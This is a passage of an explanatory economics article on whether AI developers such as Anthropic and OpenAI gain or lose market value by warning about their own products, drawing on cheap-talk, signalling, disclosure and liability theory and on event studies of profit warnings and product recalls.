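# What happens to a firm's market value when it warns about its own products: the case of AI developers

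## AI developers' warnings about their own products

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. US law required it to give buyers a prospectus, a document that describes a company's finances and the risks to them. In it, Anthropic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Anthropic (2026) reported when the sale closed that buyers had still paid about $93.5 billion for the shares. This was the most any company had ever raised in a first sale of shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

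Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the handful of developers that build the most capable AI models. Their leaders have warned the public and governments for years that the technology might do enormous harm. Most firms say as little as they can about the damage their products could cause. A car maker that announces a fault in its brakes, for example, expects to lose money. Do AI developers lose or make money by issuing their warnings?

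### Five kinds of warning

The warnings differ widely in who gives them and in what the speaker gives up by doing so. The best known is a general, one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on May 30, 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three developers as signatories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but Meta's leaders did not.

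Many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had no AI products to sell, although EMARKETER's *Over 350 AI executives warn of AI's 'risk of extinction'* described them as AI executives. The signatories included the environmental writer Bill McKibben, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and the US congressman Ted Lieu. The one-sentence statement commits them to nothing, names no company and proposes no law. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people had signed a more demanding open letter, which asked all AI labs to pause development for six months. EMARKETER noted that the heads of the labs did not sign it.

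Some developers have since gone further and called for rules or a slowdown. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a worldwide arrangement for suspending work on the most advanced models, and OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow that work if necessary. Anthropic's condition was that no competitor use the pause to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* described this condition as widely thought almost impossible to meet soon. In its internal guidelines that February, Anthropic had already separated what it would refuse to do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should avoid but would not give up alone. Meanwhile, both companies were releasing new models every four to six weeks. Amodei called for a slowdown again in September.

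A developer can also hold a model back. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs of English, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published the full version that November. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's skill at finding security holes in software. OpenAI gave up no sales by withholding GPT-2, since it was then a nonprofit with no product on the market, whereas Anthropic had paying customers who would have liked to use Mythos Preview.

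A company selling shares in the United States must list its risk factors, the things that could hurt shareholders, whereas signing a statement or withholding a model is voluntary. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus that Anthropic made public on October 26, 2026. Shareholders who lose money can sue if the company left out an important risk, so lawyers prefer to include too much, and experienced readers give the warnings less weight as a result.

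Anthropic reported the concern that AI might end humanity rather than asserting it in its own voice. The sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, starts "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The danger is also conditional on people building and running advanced systems without appropriate safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this much too mild. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the company mentioned existential risk briefly, and only in the passive voice, because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal business. Even so, few if any public companies had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), written in September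 from an early look at the document.

Employees also give warnings, usually for themselves and not for the firm. Reuters reported in the same article that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that a former colleague, Jacob Coxon, had said something similar. In most industries an employee who said this would be a whistleblower, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has himself put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak out freely.

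### What a company is worth, and who decides

Finding out whether any of these warnings cost a developer money requires a measure of the developer's worth. The usual measure is market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. If a company is listed on a stock exchange, its share price is public and changes by the second. A private company has no such price, so its valuation is based on what a few investors paid per share for new shares in its latest funding round, multiplied by the total number of shares.

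The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026, in a deal that valued the company at $900 billion before the new money. Adding the $65 billion gives the $965 billion valuation that Anthropic announced. These are the pre-money and post-money valuations, and comparing one with the other can show growth that did not happen. The new investors bought about 6.7% of the company (65/965), and the value of the remaining 93% was calculated from the price that this small group negotiated. Such investors often also get extra rights, such as a first claim on the proceeds if the company has to sell itself cheaply, so the price of their shares can overstate the value of an ordinary share. Rounds are also months apart, so if a developer gives a warning in March and raises money in August, many other events may have affected its valuation in between.

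An initial public offering, or IPO, replaces the negotiated price with a market price. The company submits a registration statement on Form S-1, which consists mainly of the prospectus, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator. The regulator's staff check that the company has disclosed what the rules require, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the public version followed in October. Banks then collect orders from investors and settle an offer price with the company. Anthropic's offer price was $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Trading began the next day, November 19, and anyone with a brokerage account could then influence the price by trading the shares.

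A company's market value depends on which shares are counted, even when the share price is public. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on the first day of trading. ABC News put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, put it at $1.3 trillion, which implies about 13.4 billion. The counts probably differ because a young company has promised many shares that it has not yet issued, to employees and to holders of debts that convert into stock. A "fully diluted" value includes these shares. Inquisitr gave a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, which also implies 18 billion shares and suggests that ABC's figure was diluted too. The two first-day values differ by about $450 billion, which is more than almost any warning could plausibly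 add or take away. Economists who study the effects of news mostly use percentage changes in the share price, which avoid this problem.

The reason for taking a share price seriously at all is that a share is a claim on future profits. Suppose investors expect a share to bring its owner D₁ dollars next year, D₂ the year after, and so on, and suppose they want a yearly return of r for waiting and for bearing the risk. Then the most they should pay is

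P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

If a share will bring in $10 a year forever and investors want a 10% annual return, it is worth $100. Investors who expect higher profits have a reason to buy at $100, which pushes the price up, and those who expect lower profits have a reason to sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which makes it the market's estimate of the share's value.

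News can change the price in two ways. If a warning persuades investors that the yearly profit will be $9 instead of $10, the price falls to $90. If it doesn't change the expected profit but makes the share seem riskier, so that investors now want an 11% return, the price falls to about $91. A warning can also raise the price if it convinces investors that the product is more powerful, and so more profitable, than they had thought.

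The estimate can be badly wrong, as bubbles have shown, and it is noisy. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on that first day and then fell to $97.17, and a swing of that size could hide the effect of a warning. The formula also counts only money that reaches shareholders. Harm to other people lowers the price only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it, lose customers or face new rules because of it. If the share price does not move after a warning of catastrophe, this does not show that investors think a catastrophe is unlikely.

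### Admissions or advertisements

Observers tend to read AI developers' warnings in one of two ways, the first of which is as admissions against interest. Courts have long given extra weight to statements that damage the speaker, reasoning that people seldom invent things to their own disadvantage. The same reasoning would make a developer's warnings more believable than its boasts. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha takes roughly this view of Amodei's essays and rejects the suspicion that he writes them to protect a market position. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the prospectus "an unusually candid warning".

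The second reading is that the warnings are advertising, lobbying, or both. In March 2023, the technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) cited his argument on the day the one-sentence statement came out. According to The Star, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the slowdown talk of June 2026 "pre-IPO marketing", and David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline competitors.

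These readings imply different outcomes, which can be checked against share prices, private funding and regulation. If warnings are admissions against interest, a developer's market value should tend to fall after a warning, investors should become harder to find or demand better terms, and governments should respond with rules that cost the developer money. If warnings are advertisements, value and funding should hold steady or rise. If they are lobbying, the rules that follow should burden rivals more than the developer that asked for them.

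Such evidence can settle whether warnings are against a developer's interest, but not whether the developer believes them, since a person can sincerely say something that is also profitable. Both the critics and the defenders sometimes confuse the two questions.

The AI record is also thin. The developers gave most of their warnings while they were private or, in Google DeepMind's case, part of Alphabet, a much larger listed company whose share price depends mainly on other things. By early December 2026, Anthropic's own shares had traded for little more than two weeks. Older technologies provide cases where the outcome is already known. Ordinary manufacturers have recalled defective products often enough for economists to average over many announcements and separate the effect of the news from chance. Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, is more like AI,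 because the scientists who invented the technique publicly warned about it in 1974, when there was hardly any industry. With nuclear power, companies and governments had to decide in advance who would pay for an accident larger than any company could afford, and investors later saw several accidents.

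## How a warning can raise or lower a firm's value

Most of a warning's effects on a share price come through the profits that investors expect, and they work in both directions:

change in value = capability + defences + rivals' burden − liability − lost customers − government action

Each term is a change in what investors think future profits are worth today. A developer that calls its model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, so investors may expect higher sales. Danger also creates demand for protection. For example, a bank that fears AI-assisted hacking may pay for a model that finds the flaws in its software before attackers do. If the warning leads to new rules, a developer that already meets them gains when its competitors have to spend money to comply, which economists call raising rivals' costs. But a warning can also lower the firm's value, because courts may award damages,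 customers may go elsewhere, and a government may delay the product, ban it or take control of it.

Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and announces that its new model can break into most companies' computer networks. The table shows calculations for two sets of invented numbers, in billions of dollars. In both, a government ban on the model would cost the developer $60 billion.

| Channel | Investors surprised, ban unlikely | Investors knew already, ban likelier |
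|---|---|---|
| Capability | +8 | +2 |
| Defences | +3 | +3 |
| Rivals' burden | +1 | +1 |
| Liability | −1 | −1 |
| Lost customers | −2 | −2 |
| Government action | −3 (5% × 60) | −12 (20% × 60) |
| New value of the developer | 106 | 91 |

The announcement is the same in both columns, but what investors knew beforehand and how they expect the government to react differ. If the model's ability surprises investors, the terms other than government action add up to 9, so the warning lowers the developer's value only if it raises the chance of a ban by more than 15 percentage points (9/60). If investors already knew about the ability, the threshold is 5 points.

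The terms also depend on one another. Investors and officials read the same announcement, so a developer can't easily persuade investors that its model is extraordinarily powerful while persuading officials that they have nothing to worry about. And since investors react only to what they did not already expect, the tenth warning in the same words should move the price less than the first did.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved for a simple market of identical investors that good news about a share's returns always raises its price. News is "good" in this sense if it makes higher returns more likely, whatever investors believed before. So a price rise after a warning suggests only that investors found the warning good for profits on balance, and doesn't show whether they found the danger real.

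### Why most of a catastrophe never reaches the price

When a firm warns of a catastrophe, the liability term does not swamp all the others, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident. For that person, owing $100,000 in damages is no worse than owing $30,000, since either debt takes everything. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it stands to lose only the $100 million.

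Suppose the developer worth 100 has a model with a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 10,000 of damage. The expected harm is 100, equal to the firm's value, but shareholders expect to lose only 1 (1% of 100). If the developer warns that the damage would be 1,000,000, they still expect to lose 1. A warning that the accident is more likely does affect them, but only slightly. If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, their expected loss rises by 1, while the expected harm, at 10,000 of damage, rises by 100.

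The same limit gives the firm less reason to prevent the accident. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident does harm h, society is best served by the x that minimises x + p(x)h. A firm with assets of only y that cares only about its average outcome minimises x + p(x)y instead. When y is much smaller than h, the firm spends too little, and when y is small enough, it spends nothing. A safety measure that cost the developer 5 and halved the 1% risk would spare the public 50 in expected harm but save shareholders only 0.5. Shavell found the problem less severe where the law makes firms pay only for negligence, since a firm can then avoid liability altogether by taking proper care.

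Insurance could in principle make the price reflect more of the harm, because an insurer that could cover the full damage would charge for the part the firm could not pay. But firms have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory or require firms to hold a minimum of assets. Shavell (2005) weighed both remedies in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Either remedy can shut out firms that have little money but would do more good than harm, and compulsory insurance can make firms careless if the insurer cannot observe how much care they take.

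Fear of human extinction gives investors no reason to sell a developer's shares and buy a supermarket's, because extinction would make all shares worthless, along with bonds, cash and houses. If investors could put their money somewhere safer, a 1% chance of extinction each year would lower the value of a share that pays $10 a year from $100 to $90, at the same 10% return. Since they cannot, the fear might instead lead people to save less and spend more now, which would lower the prices of all long-lived assets together. An economist who compared the developer's shares with the rest of the market would see little of this fall.

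A warning of upheaval could make AI shares more attractive. In a model by Andrew Chen of the US Federal Reserve Board (*Hedging the Singularity*, 2026), investors fear a sudden leap in AI that makes the economy much richer but leaves them poorer, because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Shares in listed AI companies would do well in that event, so investors buy them as insurance. If the leap has a 0.1% chance each year and cannot cause extinction, AI shares in the model cost 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs. At a 1% chance, the figures are 26.5 and 13.3. If one leap in five would kill everyone, they fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

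In this model, extinction lowers the value of AI shares more than that of other shares because it replaces some of the futures in which AI shares would have paid the most. Even so, a warning that moved investors from the mildest of these cases to the deadliest would almost double the price of AI shares. The size of this effect depends on Chen's assumptions, including a drop of a quarter in an ordinary investor's consumption. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen notes in the preface that one of its results is wrong. That result concerns whether households would block AI and does not affect these prices.

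A flat price after a warning is therefore no evidence that the danger is small. Even if investors were certain that a model would cause 10,000 of damage if it failed, they might have no reason to price in more than the first 100.

### Words, actions and silence

All of this assumes that investors believe the warning. Whether they should depends partly on whether they can check it. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories of communication assume one of two extremes: speakers can hide facts but cannot lie, or they can lie without penalty.

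The claim that AI might end humanity is close to what economists call cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows something and a listener who must act on it, when the two want somewhat different actions. They showed that the speaker will never reveal the exact truth. Listeners can learn at most which of several ranges the truth lies in, and they learn more when the two sides' interests are closer. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on cheap talk, words can reveal everything if interests match and nothing if they are directly opposed.

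In a textbook version of the model, applied to AI, the danger lies anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger deserves, while the developer always wants them 0.1 stricter, perhaps because they hurt its rivals more. If the government believed the developer's figure, the developer would add 0.1 to it, so the government cannot rely on exact figures. But the developer can still credibly send one of two messages, "mild" when the danger is below 0.3 and "serious" when it is above. The government then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the developer wants rules of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. However, "serious" covers 70% of all cases, so it gives the government rather little information.

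If the developer instead wants rules 0.1 looser than the danger deserves, the border moves to 0.7, and the developer says "serious" only in the worst 30% of cases. This is why it makes sense to trust admissions against interest, because the same word carries more information when it comes from a firm that dislikes the rules the word will bring. If the rules the two sides want differ by 0.25 or more in either direction, words carry no information. The theory predicts that a developer's general warnings will sway people only somewhat, and that stronger adjectives will add nothing. It also predicts that people who don't know which way the developer leans will have trouble interpreting its warnings.

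Actions can convey what words can't, but only if they cost less for those who have the quality being signaled. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined employers who cannot see how able job applicants are. Less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the less able workers y and the more able ones y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would end up with 0.5 (2 − 1.5) by studying and 1 by not studying, so doesn't study. A more able worker would end up with 1.25 (2 − 0.75) by studying, so does. Education then reveals ability even if it teaches nothing. If it cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

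For a developer, the comparable action is to hold a model back. Suppose that releasing a model earns 10, but that a dangerous one would also cost its developer 6 in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. Holding back then costs 4 if the model is dangerous and 10 if it is safe. If the resulting publicity is worth 7, only a developer with a dangerous model will hold back, so outsiders can believe the warning. If the publicity is worth 12, a developer with a safe model will hold back too, so doing it is not evidence of danger, even though it is costly. A dramatic warning is therefore less credible when the developer gains more from it. The limit on liability makes this worse, because the less a developer would itself lose in an accident, the smaller the gap between the two costs, and the harder it is to tell a real warning from a false one.

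Developers can also make claims that outsiders can check, such as a list of security holes a model found. Buyers can then learn something from a developer's silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up as well, and so on down. Buyers end up assuming that a silent seller has an empty box and that one who says "at least six apples" has exactly six. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can leave out facts about a product. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", and the salesman does best by telling them everything.

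On this theory, investors who know that a developer tested a model and published no result should assume the result that would hurt its share price most, which need not be the most alarming one. If investors mainly fear a ban, they will take silence to mean that the result was alarming. If they mainly value capability, they will take it to mean that the model is weak, and every developer with an alarming result will have a reason to publish.

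The argument fails if outsiders don't know that the test took place, or if publishing is expensive. Robert Verrecchia modelled the effect of expense in 1983. In his model, which *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises, a manager publishes news above a certain threshold and withholds anything below it. Suppose firms are worth anything from 0 to 100, with all values equally likely, and publishing costs 10. A firm worth 20 has 10 left after publishing. If it stays silent, investors value it at the average of all silent firms, which is also 10 if those are the firms worth less than 20. So only firms worth more than 20 publish. If publishing costs 30, the threshold rises to 60.

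When disclosure is costly, investors can no longer assume that a silent firm has the worst possible result. A developer that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability may help criminals and competitors, so its disclosure costs are high. Verrecchia's result predicts that such developers will often say nothing, and that investors won't be able to tell a terrible result from a mediocre one.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

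Verrecchia treated the cost of publishing as fixed, but for an AI developer much of it depends on how competitors react. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) modelled that reaction. Ding began with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which came with Project Glasswing, a programme to help others repair the security holes that the model had found. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding noted that a competitor could easily hear the announcement that way, because a warning can also advertise a technical advance.

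The model has two developers, A and B. First, A tests its system and privately learns whether it has evidence of a dangerous capability, whether its research is at an advanced stage, and how much a report would cost to prepare. A then publishes a warning or stays silent, but it can warn only if it has evidence. If A warns, defenders repair the weakness. B sees only whether A warned, and then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next round of research.

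The warning proves that the danger exists but contains nothing about A's progress. B can still draw conclusions about that progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In Ding's numerical example, A is advanced in 70% of cases where it finds a danger and 10% of cases where it doesn't. The confirmed danger makes rushing riskier for B, but A's probable lead makes catching up more valuable. In the example, B gains from speeding up only if the chance that A is advanced is at least 60%.

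An advanced developer warns less often because it loses more from being chased, 3 in the example against 1 for a less advanced developer, and B knows this. If B sped up after every warning, so few advanced developers would warn that the chance of A being advanced, given a warning, would drop to about 44%, and chasing would not be profitable. If B never sped up, advanced developers would warn as often as others, the chance would be 70%, and chasing would be profitable. B therefore speeds up after only some warnings, 61% of them when a warning brings A a benefit of 4 before costs. Advanced developers then report 18% of their dangerous findings and the others 28%. For example, a developer whose report would cost 3, not counting any loss from being chased, publishes it if its research is less advanced and hides the same evidence if it is ahead.

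So the public hears least from the developers with the most advanced work. For investors, a voluntary warning is weaker evidence of a lead than a compulsory one, because if the law made A publish every dangerous finding, B would put the chance that A is ahead at the full 70% and always speed up. A's loss when B speeds up also reduces A's market value. When the benefit of warning is very small, all developers may stay silent, because each expects B to treat a lone warning as proof of an advanced project.

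A government might respond by paying developers to report. In Ding's example, raising the benefit of reporting from 4 to 7 nearly doubles the share of dangerous findings that developers publish, but B then speeds up after every warning. Compared with having no warnings, the warnings lower the probability of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at a benefit of 4 and raise it by 0.077 points at 7. The accident risk is lowest at a benefit of about 2.5, and above 4.95 the warnings do more harm than good. An official who looked only at the published reports would miss this change, because the share of reports from advanced developers stays at about 60%.

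If developers get no outside reward, voluntary warnings always make accidents less likely in this model. A developer then gains only from a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, so it would not pay for the report and accept a faster rival unless the repairs reduced the risk by more than the race increased it. But Ding counts publicity as an outside reward. If a warning also works as an advertisement, a developer may profit from it even when it makes an accident more likely.

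A confidential channel reduces accident risk more than a subsidy does. Suppose A can also report to defenders without B finding out, for a benefit of 3.75 instead of 4. Advanced developers then send about a third of their reports confidentially. B speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. If it did so more often, every advanced developer would switch to the confidential channel, and B would have no reason to speed up after a public warning. The reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, to 0.159 percentage points.

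These results assume that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large, a warning would discourage B. Ding also left out direct evidence of capability, whereas Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning about Mythos Preview, so its rivals did not have to guess how capable the model was. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access programme shortly afterwards, but Ding found that no one can tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. Ding's better-documented case of a rival's reaction comes from mathematics. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This supports the idea that developers try to match each other's progress, though OpenAI was reacting to a rumour of success and not to a warning.

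## Event studies, and what they show about ordinary firms that warn

A warning can raise or lower a firm's share price, and theory alone doesn't settle which. Economists measure the effect with an event study, which compares how a share's price moved when some news came out with how it would probably have moved otherwise. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traced the method back to James Dolley, who in 1933 examined 95 stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several smaller ones. The price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. But these were raw price changes, which could reflect a rise in the whole stock market rather than the split, so researchers now subtract the market's movement first.

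### How the method works

Suppose a company announces on a Tuesday that its product has a fault. Its shares fall 4% that day, but the whole market falls 1%. To work out how much of the 4% to blame on the announcement, a researcher first studies the share's ordinary behaviour over an estimation window, often 120 to 250 trading days that end before the news. The market model describes that behaviour with a straight line:

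R = a + bRₘ + e

Here R is the share's return (its percentage gain or loss) on one day, and Rₘ is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500 on the same day. The number b measures how strongly the share follows the market, a is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and e is the difference between R and a + bRₘ. The researcher chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squares of e over the window.

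Suppose this gives a = 0.05% and b = 1.5. On a day when the market loses 1%, the share should then lose 1.45% (0.05 − 1.5 × 1). It lost 4%, so its abnormal return is −2.55%. If the company made its announcement after the exchange closed, or if some investors were slow to hear of it, part of the reaction will come on Wednesday. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over an event window of a few days to get the cumulative abnormal return. If Wednesday's abnormal return is −0.45%, the two-day total is −3%. The event window must not overlap the estimation window, or the reaction would affect the estimates of a and b.

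Shares also move on days without any announcement, so the researcher compares the abnormal return with the standard deviation of e, which measures the usual size of these movements. If the standard deviation is 2.5%, the abnormal return will be between −4.9% and +4.9% (1.96 × 2.5) on about 95% of ordinary days. By convention, economists call a result statistically significant only if it falls outside that range. Tuesday's −2.55% is well inside it. A share like this one moves at least that much, up or down, on about three ordinary days in ten.

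Averaging over many announcements makes smaller effects visible because the random movements of unrelated companies on different dates partly cancel out. The standard deviation of an average over N announcements is only 2.5%/√N. MacKinlay demonstrated this with 600 quarterly profit announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index between 1989 and 1993. In 238 of them, profits fell short of analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and the shares did on average 0.68% worse that day than the market model predicted. The standard error of this average, or the typical size of its random error, was only 0.10%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. After the 189 announcements that beat the forecasts by more than 2.5%, the abnormal return averaged +0.97%. After the other 173, it averaged −0.09%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

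### Why a single warning rarely stands out

A researcher who has only one company and one warning can't average out the share's unrelated movements. If those movements have a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, the share has to move by about 5% in a day to stand out. A warning that truly took 5% off the company's value would be detected only about half the time, because other movements that day could offset part of the fall. A true effect of 2% would be detected about one time in eight. For a share with a standard deviation of 2%, MacKinlay puts the chance of detecting a 2% effect at 17% with one company and 99% with 20.

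For a company worth $1.5 trillion, 4.9% is about $74 billion, so a warning could destroy $70 billion of shareholders' wealth without producing a significant result. A result that isn't significant therefore does not show that the warning was harmless. Tuesday's −2.55% is compatible with a true effect between −7.5% and +2.4%.

Allowing investors more time to absorb the news makes an effect harder to detect, because random movements accumulate. Over ten trading days, the standard deviation grows from 2.5% to 7.9% (2.5 × √10), and the share has to move by 15.5% to be distinguishable from chance. MacKinlay calculated that the chance of detecting a true effect of 1% across 50 companies was 94% with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns.

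Many companies react at once to a warning about a whole industry, so a researcher can average their returns to reduce the effect of random movements. This works well only if those movements are unrelated, but shares in the same industry tend to rise and fall together even after the researcher has subtracted the market's movement. Suppose the abnormal returns of any two AI companies have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The table shows how far the average share would then have to fall in one day to stand out.

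| Number of companies | Unrelated movements | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Increasing the sample from 10 companies to 100 hardly helps, because all 100 are exposed to the same other news that day. A researcher who overlooked the correlation and used the 1.5% threshold for ten companies would find a "significant" reaction on about 40% of ordinary days. Studies of nuclear accidents have the same problem, because an accident affects every reactor owner on the same date.

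Investors may also expect the news. If they put the probability of an announcement at p, and it would cost the company C, its market value is already lower by pC and falls only by the remaining (1 − p)C when the announcement comes. For example, a warning that costs a company $10 billion, and that investors thought 80% likely, lowers its value by only $2 billion on the day. In MacKinlay's data, the shares of companies with disappointing profits had already lost 0.86% against the market model in the 20 trading days before the announcement, which is more than they lost on the day itself. New regulation is even harder to study, because politicians debate it for months and prices adjust a little whenever the odds change.

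Other news on the same day, called a confounding event, can also move the price. Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, looked up 91 car recalls in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that on 64% of the days the newspaper had also published other stories about the same company. The effects of good and bad stories tend to cancel out when averaged over many recalls, but a researcher studying a single recall can't separate its effect from that of the other news.

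A newly listed company has no past returns from which to estimate a and b. Researchers then usually assume that a is 0 and b is 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. MacKinlay advised against this unless there is no alternative. If the true b is 2 and the market falls 2%, this method gives an abnormal return of −2% even if nothing happened to the company.

### Profit warnings

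A company that expects disappointing profits can wait for its next scheduled report or announce them early, in what is called a profit warning. IR Impact's *Bring on the profit warnings* (2017) reports that Dayanandan and colleagues found an average abnormal return of −14% on the day of the warning when the economy was growing and −10.7% when it was shrinking. Dayanandan said the drop was larger during growth because investors don't expect such warnings in good times. Competitors' shares also fell, more for domestic competitors than for foreign ones.

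Much of that loss comes from the lower profits, which shareholders would have learned about anyway. To isolate the effect of warning early, researchers have to compare companies with equally bad results, some of which warned and some of which did not. Kasznik and Lev (1995), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied companies whose profits turned out far better or worse than expected. Half had disclosed nothing beforehand, and fewer than 10% had published a numerical forecast. According to the summary in Rees and Twedt (2010), *Earnings Guidance and Beating Analysts Forecasts*, companies that warned of bad news lost significantly more value than similar companies that did not. The comparison covers the total price response, including the silent companies' losses when they published their results.

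This fits poorly with the theory that investors assume the worst of any company that stays silent, perhaps because investors often don't know that the company has bad news to hide.

If warning early costs shareholders more, managers need some other reason to warn. *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Douglas Skinner's study of 93 Nasdaq companies in the 1980s, proposes that they fear lawsuits. Shareholders who bought at a high price can sue managers for concealing bad news, and an early warning weakens that claim. Skinner found that companies warned ahead of about 25% of very disappointing results but made announcements ahead of fewer than 10% of other results. Elayan and Pukthuanthong (2009) list several later papers that also found that US law encourages warnings.

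The companies that warned may also have been in worse shape than those that didn't. Suppose two companies miss their forecasts by the same amount, but the one that warns is also about to lose its largest customer. Its shares will fall further even if the warning itself does no damage. Kasznik and Lev's data give some support to this explanation, since companies tended to warn about lasting problems and keep quiet about temporary ones.

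Tucker (2007), in *Is openness penalized*, tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each company is to warn, given what outsiders can observe about it. A company that warns when its observable traits made this unlikely probably had a hidden reason, so the model uses the unexplained part of the decision to estimate how much other bad news there was. Tucker found that companies that warned had more of this other bad news than companies that stayed silent. After the correction, the warning companies' returns were still lower up to five days after the results came out. When Tucker extended the period by three months, the two groups' returns were similar, and Tucker concludes that investors do not ultimately penalise openness.

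That conclusion is less secure than the short-run result. Over three months, random movements can hide a difference of a few percentage points. The correction also depends on assumptions about how companies decide to warn. *Earnings warnings*, a doctoral dissertation, also concludes that selection makes warnings look more harmful than they are, but it finds that bad-news warnings still have a negative effect after correcting for selection. It also finds that companies were more willing to warn when the market was likely to react mildly. If so, the companies that stayed silent may be the ones that a warning would have hurt most.

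The content of a warning matters too. Church and Donker (2010), in *Profit warnings*, studied 149 companies listed in Amsterdam between 2000 and 2002. Among those that warned several times in a row, the ones that gave more detail suffered smaller losses. Church and Donker attributed this to detail narrowing the gap between what managers know and what shareholders know.

### Product recalls

A product recall is more like an AI developer's warning than a profit warning is, because it concerns danger to customers rather than money. In the classic study, *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Jarrell and Peltzman examined recalls of drugs and cars. They estimated that a company's value falls by about twelve times the direct costs of a recall, such as repairing or destroying the products. They attributed the excess mainly to lost goodwill, meaning that customers trust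 the company less and buy less from it in future. They also found that competitors' shares fell.

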